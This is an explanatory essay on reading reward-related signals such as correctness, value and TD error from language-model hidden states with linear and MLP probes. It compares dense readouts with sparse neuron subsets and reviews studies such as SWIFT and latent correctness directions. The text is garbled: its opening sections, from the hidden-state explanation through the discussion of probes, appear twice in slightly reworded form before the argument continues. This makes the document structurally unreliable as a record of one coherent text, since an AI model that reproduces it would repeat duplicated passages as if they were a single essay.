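# Sparse neuron subsets and full hidden states as readouts of reward-related signals in language models

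## Reward-related signals, hidden states and probes

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each token it computes long lists of numbers that don't appear in the text. A small classifier that takes these numbers as input can predict, better than chance, whether the answer will be correct, even before the model has generated any of it. Most researchers give the classifier a whole list, but *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) claims that fewer than 1% of the entries suffice.

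### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds two vectors of the same length to it. The attention block computes one using information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block (also called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) computes the other from the current token's vector alone. The token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its embedding plus everything added up to and including that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary and uses these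 scores to choose the next token.

One entry of the hidden state is a *coordinate*. An *MLP neuron* is a different object, which exists only inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length:

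MLP(x) = B φ(Ax + a) + b

The entries of φ(Ax + a) are the MLP neurons. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 1) and a neuron has input weights (1, −1), the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. If φ is ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's activation is also 1. With output weights (0.5, 3), the neuron adds 1 × (0.5, 3) to the hidden state, which becomes (2.5, 4). A single neuron can therefore change every coordinate, and the contributions of many neurons are summed in each one.

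Researchers use "neuron" for both hidden-state coordinates and MLP neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes in its background section that the word can mean one dimension of any activation, but uses it for MLP neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), do the same. Xu and colleagues use it for coordinates. The two usages give different counts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates at each layer and four MLP neurons per coordinate, 1% of a layer is about 41 coordinates or 164 MLP neurons. "Unit" is a convenient word for either, and also for a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set.

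Theory also suggests that a single coordinate of the hidden state is less likely than a single MLP neuron to carry a signal on its own. Layers read the hidden state, and add to it, by matrix multiplication. One could therefore rotate the hidden state, mixing all its coordinates, and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the model's outputs. A signal that had occupied one coordinate would then be spread over all of them. This does not work for MLP neurons, because φ acts on each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates of the hidden state, or to be sparse there, unless training happens to make them so.

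Training does seem to favor particular coordinates of the hidden state. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. These models performed about as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the hidden state. Transformers evidently don't need special coordinates, but ordinary training produces them anyway. The probable main cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, though the researchers don't consider this proven.

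Extreme values alone do not show that a coordinate is meaningful. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this more directly. They matched each coordinate of one model with the single best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation again on sentences not used for the matching. It averaged 0.27 for the models as trained and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference but one with the same sign in all twelve pairs of models. Rotations optimised for the purpose generally did better than the original coordinates. Individual coordinates are thus a somewhat better place to look than random directions, at least for the linguistic properties and brain responses that the group also tested, but the study did not test reward.

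### Four quantities that go by the name of reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number a system receives based on how well it did. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the simplest reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This reward is called *final correctness*, and its value isn't determined until the response ends.

*Value* is the expected reward from some point along the way:

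V(s) = E[r | s]

Here s is the question plus whatever the model has generated so far (reinforcement learning calls this the "state", which is unrelated to the hidden state). Since r is 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that the response will end in a correct answer. This probability depends on the model, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one. Researchers can't observe the value directly, but they can estimate it by having the model complete the response many times from s and measuring the share of correct answers.

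The *TD error*, short for temporal difference error, is the change in value from one step to the next:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At the last step, r replaces the value of the finished text.

A *reward model score* is the output of a reward model, a separate network that developers train to grade text, often on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The score need not be a probability. It also need not track correctness, since a fluent wrong answer may outscore a clumsy right one. Some reward models, called process reward models, grade individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

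Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. In one attempt, its first paragraph sets up the right equation, its second drops a minus sign, and its third gives a wrong answer. With γ = 1, the numbers might be as follows.

| Point in the response | Value | TD error of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 0.5 | none yet |
| After paragraph 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |
| After paragraph 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
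| After paragraph 3 | r = 0 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

The value stays above zero after the second paragraph because some continuations would have corrected the slip. If this one had corrected it, the last TD error would have been 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. The three errors in the table sum to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting value.

Value, TD error and final correctness can differ at the same step. After paragraph 1, the value is high, the TD error is positive and the final correctness is 0. On an easy problem, a routine step can have a value of 0.95 and a TD error of about zero. Correctness and value are still related, because a classifier that minimises squared error in predicting final correctness, r, will tend towards the average of r over all responses with similar inputs. That average is the value, as far as the inputs reveal it. A researcher can therefore train on final correctness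 and report an estimate of value.

TD errors are harder to measure than values because each is a difference between two noisy estimates. With ten completions at each point, the +0.3 in the table would have a standard error of about 0.2.

### What a probe computes

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Researchers run a trained model on a set of inputs and record its activations at some layer. They pair each recording with a label, such as whether the answer was correct, and train the probe on these pairs while keeping the original model fixed. They then measure how well the probe predicts the labels.

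A *linear probe* multiplies each coordinate by its own weight and adds up the results, giving w·h + b for a hidden state h. For a yes-or-no label, a squashing function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the hidden state extends in one direction. A *two-layer MLP probe* computes many such sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains:

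w·ReLU(Wh + c) + d

A two-layer probe can detect patterns that no single direction captures, such as "exactly one of these two coordinates is high". It also has many more parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a two-layer probe with 1,024 intermediate units, the width Xu and colleagues use for value, has about 4.2 million.

That flexibility makes probe results harder to interpret, since a large enough probe may memorise its training examples or learn to do the task itself. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang checked for this by also training probes on randomised labels, which a probe could get right only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the randomised ones, and it tended to be high for linear probes but low for non-linear ones. Pimentel and colleagues instead favoured complex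 probes, arguing that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information is present. I think both positions are defensible because they address different questions.

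## Reward-related signals, hidden states and probes

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at every token it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in the text. A small classifier that takes these numbers as input can predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer will be correct, even before the model has generated any of it. Most researchers give the classifier the whole list, but Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) claim in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that fewer than 1% of the entries are enough.

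### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds two more vectors of the same length to it. The attention block computes one using information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, also called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), computes the other from the current token's vector alone. The running total after a given layer is the *hidden state* for that token at that layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next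 token.

One entry of the hidden state is a *coordinate*. An *MLP neuron* is a different object, which exists only inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length:

MLP(x) = B φ(Ax + a) + b

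The entries of φ(Ax + a) are the MLP neurons. For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (2, 1), and one MLP neuron has input weights (1, −1) and zero bias. The weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. If φ is ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's activation is 1. With output weights (0.5, 3), the neuron adds (0.5, 3) to the hidden state, which becomes (2.5, 4). A single neuron can therefore change every coordinate of the hidden state, and in a full model many neurons contribute to each coordinate.

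Researchers use "neuron" for both a coordinate of the hidden state and a neuron in an MLP. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to one dimension of any activation, but uses it for MLP neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also use it for MLP neurons, while Xu and colleagues use it for coordinates. The two usages give different counts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and four times as many MLP neurons at each layer, 1% of a layer's coordinates is about 41, while 1% of its MLP neurons is about 164. "Unit" can refer to either, and also to a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set.

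In theory, a single coordinate of the hidden state should also be less informative than a single MLP neuron. Layers take in the hidden state and add to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate it, mixing all its coordinates, and adjust the matrices to keep the model's outputs the same. A signal that had occupied one coordinate would then be spread over all of them. This does not work for MLP neurons, because φ acts on each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates of the hidden state, and so no reason to expect sparsity there, unless some quirk of training produces it.

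Ordinary training does seem to make some coordinates of the hidden state special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer exchanges vectors with the hidden state. These models performed about as well as the original, and their hidden-state values followed the distribution expected of arbitrary coordinates, so transformers evidently don't need special ones. The main suspected cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, though the three researchers don't consider this proven.

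A coordinate can take extreme values without being meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for meaning more directly by matching each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measuring the correlation again on sentences not used for the matching. It averaged 0.27 for the models as trained and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all twelve pairs of models. Rotations optimised for the purpose generally did better than the original coordinates. Individual coordinates are therefore a somewhat better place to look for signals than random directions, at least for the linguistic properties and brain responses that the group also tested, which did not include reward.

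### Four quantities that go by the name of reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number a system receives for how well it did. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the simplest reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is *final correctness*, and nobody knows it for certain until the response ends.

*Value* is the expected reward from some point along the way:

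V(s) = E[r | s]

Here s is the question plus the text the model has generated so far. (This is called the "state" in reinforcement learning, but it is different from the hidden state.) Since r is 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that the response will end in a correct answer. This probability depends on the model, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one. Researchers can't observe value directly, but they can estimate it by having the model complete the response many times from s and calculating the share of correct answers.

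The *TD error*, short for temporal difference error, is the change in value from one step to the next:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At the last step, r replaces the value of the finished text.

A *reward model score* comes from a separate network that developers train to grade text, often using human judgements of which of two responses is better. The score is not necessarily a probability or a measure of correctness, since a fluent wrong answer may well score higher than a clumsy correct one. Process reward models grade individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

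Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. In one attempt, its first paragraph sets up the right equation, its second drops a minus sign, and its third gives a wrong answer. With γ = 1, the numbers might be as follows.

| Point in the response | Value | TD error of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 0.5 | none yet |
| After paragraph 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |
| After paragraph 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
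| After paragraph 3 | r = 0 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

The value stays above zero after the second paragraph because some continuations would have corrected the slip. If this one had corrected it, the last TD error would have been 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. The three errors in the table add up to −0.5, the final reward minus the starting value.

These quantities can differ, even early in a response. After paragraph 1, the value is high and the TD error is positive, yet this response will end with a reward of 0. On an easy problem, a routine step can have a value of 0.95 and a TD error of about zero. A researcher can still train a classifier on final correctness and report an estimate of value, because a classifier that minimises squared error in predicting r will tend towards the average of r over all responses with similar inputs. That average is the value, as far as it can be determined from the inputs.

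TD errors are harder to measure than values because each is a difference between two noisy estimates. With ten completions at each point, the +0.3 in the table would have a standard error of about 0.2.

### What a probe computes

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activations. Belinkov (2021) describes the standard procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run a trained model on a set of inputs and record its activations at some layer. They pair each recording with a label, such as whether the model's answer was correct, and train the probe on these pairs while keeping the original model fixed.

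A *linear probe* multiplies each coordinate by its own weight and adds up the results, giving w·h + b for a hidden state h. For a yes-or-no label, a squashing function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the hidden state extends in one direction. A *two-layer MLP probe* computes many such sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains:

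w·ReLU(Wh + c) + d

A two-layer probe can detect patterns that no single direction captures, such as "exactly one of these two coordinates is high". It also has many more parameters than a linear probe. For a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a two-layer probe with 1,024 intermediate units, the width Xu and colleagues use for value, has about 4.2 million.

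A flexible probe may memorise its training examples instead of detecting information in the model's representations. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang checked for this by also training probes on randomised labels, which a probe could get right only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the randomised ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues, however, argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Both positions are defensible, because the total information present can differ from the information that is easy to extract.

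Either type of probe can take as input the whole hidden state (a *dense readout*) or only a small selected set of units (a *sparse readout*).

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, the usual measure of success is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. If a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

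AUC depends only on how the scores rank the questions. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a high AUC doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success. A perfect estimate of value also doesn't guarantee a high AUC. If half the questions in a test set have a value of 0.8 and half have 0.2, a probe that outputs these exact values gets an AUC of 0.80. If every question has a value of 0.5, a probe that outputs 0.5 for each gets an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.7 may therefore be poor on one set of questions and close to the highest achievable on another.

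### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is *decodable* from the activations, but not that the model *uses* it, i.e. that the output would change if the information were absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample that shows how what a hidden state contains can differ from what the model outputs. Let the right label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state contain Z exactly. The model computes a score of 0 for class zero and Z − 2 for class one. Since Z − 2 is always −2 or −1, the model always picks class zero and is wrong half the time, even though a probe on the hidden state would be right every time.

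Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results on whether real models use the properties that probes detect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a certain property never varied, making it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. However, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb number to adjust hidden states, the model improved on examples designed to test agreement, so it apparently uses the information the probe detected. All three groups had to alter the training data or the activations because probe accuracy alone does not show whether a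 model uses a property.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a property correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead rely on the identity of the word. Similarly, a probe for correctness may be detecting something that makes some questions easier than others.

A probe on a few units can predict as well as a probe on the whole hidden state even when many other units carry the same information. Suppose that only coordinate 7 carries value in one model, while 500 coordinates, including coordinate 7, each carry a copy in another. In both models, a probe on coordinate 7 will have the same AUC as a probe on the whole state. In the second model, however, a probe on any of the other 499 coordinates would do as well, and overwriting coordinate 7 might not change the model's answers. Since AUC can't distinguish these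 cases, researchers also need to check whether different sets of the same size predict equally well, whether the remaining coordinates still predict without the chosen ones, and whether overwriting the chosen ones changes the model's behaviour.

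## The case for reading the whole hidden state

A signal can be strong in the whole hidden state and almost absent from any small part of it. Suppose each of a model's 4,096 coordinates is, on average, 0.02 standard deviations higher before correct answers than before incorrect ones, and the coordinates vary independently. A probe on a single coordinate would have an AUC of about 0.51. A probe on 41 coordinates (1%) would reach 0.54, and one that added up all 4,096 would reach 0.82, because the differences accumulate faster than the noise. Coordinates in real models don't vary independently, so the gap could be larger or smaller, but a sparse readout would be a poor choice for a signal spread this widely.

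With a dense readout, researchers also don't have to guess which coordinates matter, because training can give uninformative ones weights near zero. If they discard a coordinate beforehand, the probe can't use it. However, a dense probe has more weights to estimate and may need more examples.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and added a small extra output, called a "value head", to the model. At the last token of the question, the head was trained to predict the share of the 30 answers that were correct. This prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", estimates value before the response begins. On new questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, their 52-billion-parameter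 model had an AUC of 0.864.

P(IK) also depended on the rest of the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article with the answer before the question. P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. A model that had learned it only from trivia had an AUC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

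A score like this might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different training data. The average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B on questions that only A answered correctly, and 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B on questions that only B answered correctly. P(IK) therefore contained a little information about the particular model.

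In these experiments, the team fine-tuned the entire model along with the value head. The fine-tuning could have created the signal, so the results don't show what the hidden states contained beforehand. Later studies avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and training only the probe.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. They then averaged the hidden states in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

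w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

The vector w is the *latent correctness direction* (LCD). A new question's score is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

For example, if the averages are (4, 4) for correct answers and (1, 0) for incorrect ones, then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 2). A question with hidden state (3.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4, which is on the "correct" side. Every coordinate contributes to the score, weighted by the difference between its two averages.

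The group tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose each model's best layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, computed the LCD from other TriviaQA questions, and applied it unchanged to five further datasets. For comparison, they trained an "assessor" to predict success from a separate OpenAI model's text embedding of the question, without access to the answering model's activations.

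| Test questions | AUC of the LCD, range over six models | AUC of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor did better than the LCD for five of the six models, so one can predict success on trivia quite well without looking inside the model. The argument for using hidden states comes from the other datasets, where, leaving out GSM8K, the LCD beat both the assessor and the model's own stated confidence in 22 of 24 model-dataset pairs. The LCD also worked well with only 160 questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540.

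The failure on GSM8K is harder to interpret. More trivia questions did not help, but a direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed from GSM8K questions predicted success on other GSM8K questions reasonably well. The hidden states therefore contain relevant information about these problems, but not along the trivia direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were also mostly orthogonal to one another, and the group suggests that some reflect dataset-specific cues. I think this is good evidence against a single correctness direction for all tasks. It is less of a problem for dense readouts in general, since one can train a new probe for each task.

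Hidden states can also predict success on tasks that require reasoning. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657.

A linear probe may still miss part of the signal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer probes that have 256 intermediate units. Under ordinary generation, the two-layer probes predicted success little or no better. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, however, they raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.76 when predicting whether a majority vote of five answers would be correct. When the target was the model's success rate instead, the two-layer probes lost more accuracy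 at high reasoning than the linear ones.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a two-layer probe on the last layer to estimate value throughout a response. Their loss is the sum of squared TD errors. It pulls the probe's output towards the reward at the end of a response, and towards the probe's estimate at the next token everywhere earlier. Information about the outcome thus reaches the start of the response step by step. At test time, they needed only the estimate after the question.

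Zhu and colleagues tested two models that accept both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and called a question easy if all three of the model's attempts were correct. On MMBench, a general test with images, their probe separated easy from hard questions with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.91, while the best of five alternative methods reached 0.81 and 0.76. On GSM8K the probe had almost no advantage, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.68 against 0.66 and 0.68 for the best alternative. A probe trained on science questions still had an AUC of 0.89 on MMBench, but one trained on Qwen2.5-7B was at chance on Llama-3.1-8B, so Zhu and colleagues train a separate probe for each model.

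Xu and colleagues also use a TD loss to train their two-layer value probe on a full hidden state, and remove most of its inputs only afterwards.

These AUCs do not show whether a score works as a probability. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual correctness, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25. Part of the improvement with size may have nothing to do with the hidden states, because outcomes are easier to predict for a model that is nearly always right.

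### Choosing among finished answers

A common way to improve accuracy is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model generates N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. The reward model is usually a large language model that has to read every answer. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the reward model with SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), a small probe that uses hidden states the generating model has already computed.

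For each token t in an answer, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector hₜ. It then computes a score rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1, where σ is the squashing function:

rₜ = u·hₜ + b₁

gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + b₂)

The score for the whole answer is the weighted average over its tokens:

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

If one token has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a score of −1 and a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is 1.7, compared with an unweighted average of 0.5. Training on correct and incorrect answers determines u, v and the two constants. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus the embedding, each with 4,096 coordinates, so hₜ has 135,168 entries and SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. The reward models in the comparison have between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

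Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each of three models and each dataset, using 6,000 questions with eight answers each, and tested it on 500 questions. They compared it with six published reward models and with a version of one of the six, Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on five of their six datasets, averaged over the three models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

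| Dataset | SWIFT | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | Best of the six published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 71.7 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 77.8 | 73.8 |

The largest gains are too big to be noise. With 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT reached 62.6% on MATH, against 53.4% for the best alternative and 47.2% for a single answer. Each of these percentages has a standard error of about 2 points. The 0.6-point lead on GSM8K could easily be chance. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Eurus-7B, since the published models had not trained on answers from these language models. But the researchers adjusted relatively few of Eurus-7B's parameters, and more thorough fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

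The difference in computation is much larger than the difference in accuracy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, about 26,000 times as many as SWIFT. Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT took orders of magnitude less time and computation. But SWIFT needs access to the hidden states, which companies with closed models don't usually provide, and it must be trained again for every model.

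Best-of-N sampling also rules out the possibility that a probe succeeds only by recognizing hard questions. All N answers are responses to the same question, so its difficulty can't help the probe choose between them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also separates recognizing hard questions from recognizing correct answers, in models that run their layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still helped to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

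More recent methods use hidden states from particular points in the reasoning. *HSRM* (2026) describes a best-of-N scorer that takes only the states at the ends of reasoning steps, marked by line breaks or full stops, so its input is much shorter than one state per token. It is harder to determine whether such states can also show where an answer went wrong, because a label for the final answer doesn't identify the faulty step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore compares probes trained on final correctness with probes trained on the success rate of sampled continuations or on the failure step itself.

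### How much of the input a dense readout needs

SWIFT works almost as well with far fewer inputs. When Guo and colleagues gave it only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on the three mathematics datasets was 74.5%, compared with 74.6% for all layers. This version has about 33,000 parameters. They also tried giving SWIFT the scores the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary instead of hidden states. On MATH its average fell from 57.5% to 52.8%, still about equal to the best published reward model. These results suggest that the layers contain much of the same information and that a good part of the signal is available at the model's output.

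Other results also suggest that the choice of layer matters less than one might expect. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that estimates value from the hidden states of the model being trained, instead of training a separate network, a common approach. The estimator is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation between its estimates and the target values was 0.834 at layer 19 and 0.807 at layer 1. A model has done very little processing by layer 1, so fairly superficial features of the text may account for much of the prediction.

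Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, however, found that early layers predicted poorly and that the best layer was usually in the second half of the model. The results may differ because they used only the question's last token. At an early layer, that token's hidden state contains little information beyond the token itself, which may be just a question mark. The ridge regression used averages over the last ten tokens, and its input included reasoning as well as the prompt.

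One can also compress the hidden state within a layer. In a pilot experiment on MATH, Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each answer and reduced the average to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. A linear classifier on these 50 numbers distinguished correct from incorrect answers with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 50 numbers is a weighted sum of all 4,096 coordinates, so this result is not evidence for a sparse readout.

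The same distinction limits a theoretical argument for sparsity. Xu and colleagues note that, for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, the log-likelihood ratio can in principle summarise everything relevant in the hidden state as a single number. This ratio compares how probable the hidden state is among correct and among incorrect answers. They conclude that a few coordinates could be enough. That is possible, but a supporter of dense readouts can reply that the ratio may depend on every coordinate, as an LCD score does.

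### What a dense probe leaves unexplained

Xu and colleagues object that probes on the full hidden state are black boxes, because they can decode reward-related information without showing how the model stores it. This is true of the LCD. If all the hidden states were rotated, the two averages and w would rotate with them, and every question would keep its score. The AUC is therefore the same whether the signal occupies one coordinate or runs through all 4,096, so the probe's accuracy alone can't provide evidence about individual coordinates.

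Looking at the probe's weights helps only a little. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) on them makes the same predictions as one with weights (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), so which coordinate appears important depends on details of training. The weights of an LCD don't have this ambiguity, but they depend on scale. A coordinate with values a hundred times larger than the rest can have a large difference in averages, and so a large weight, even if it is bad at separating correct from incorrect answers.

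For many purposes this doesn't matter. SWIFT is useful if it picks correct answers, and a value estimate for reinforcement learning is useful if it is accurate, wherever in the hidden state the information comes from. Users of dense probes can also limit their claims to what prediction supports. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, treats a successful linear probe as evidence that a property is linearly separable at a given layer, and explicitly treats whether the model uses that direction as a separate question.

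This reply is less convincing when the aim is to understand the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they care more about understanding model internals than about predictive power, and they chose a simple linear probe for that reason. The probe's success shows that the information can be read without complicated decoding, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produce the signal or how many coordinates carry it.

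Cutting a linear probe from 4,097 parameters to 42 would also save almost no computation compared with the billions of operations the model performs for each token. The case for a sparse readout therefore depends mainly on whether the selected coordinates help explain how the model works.

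## The case for a different set of units

A few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or MLP neurons, the main alternatives to hidden-state coordinates, may carry most of a signal even if no small set of coordinates does. Each feature or neuron takes the whole hidden state as input. Xu and colleagues and users of dense probes could therefore both be right: reward-related signals could be sparse, and reading one may still require every coordinate.

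### Why coordinates may be the wrong units

The earlier point that one could rotate the hidden state without changing the model's outputs takes one line of algebra to prove. If a layer reads the hidden state h by computing Wh for some matrix W, then for any rotation R,

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

because Rᵀ undoes R. A model that holds Rh instead of h, and uses WRᵀ instead of W, does the same computation. Most current models also divide the hidden state by its overall size before reading it, but rotation leaves that size unchanged.

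Rotating the activations of MLP neurons before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterward changes what the model computes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call a set of axes a *privileged basis* if the architecture encourages features to line up with them, as this nonlinearity does.

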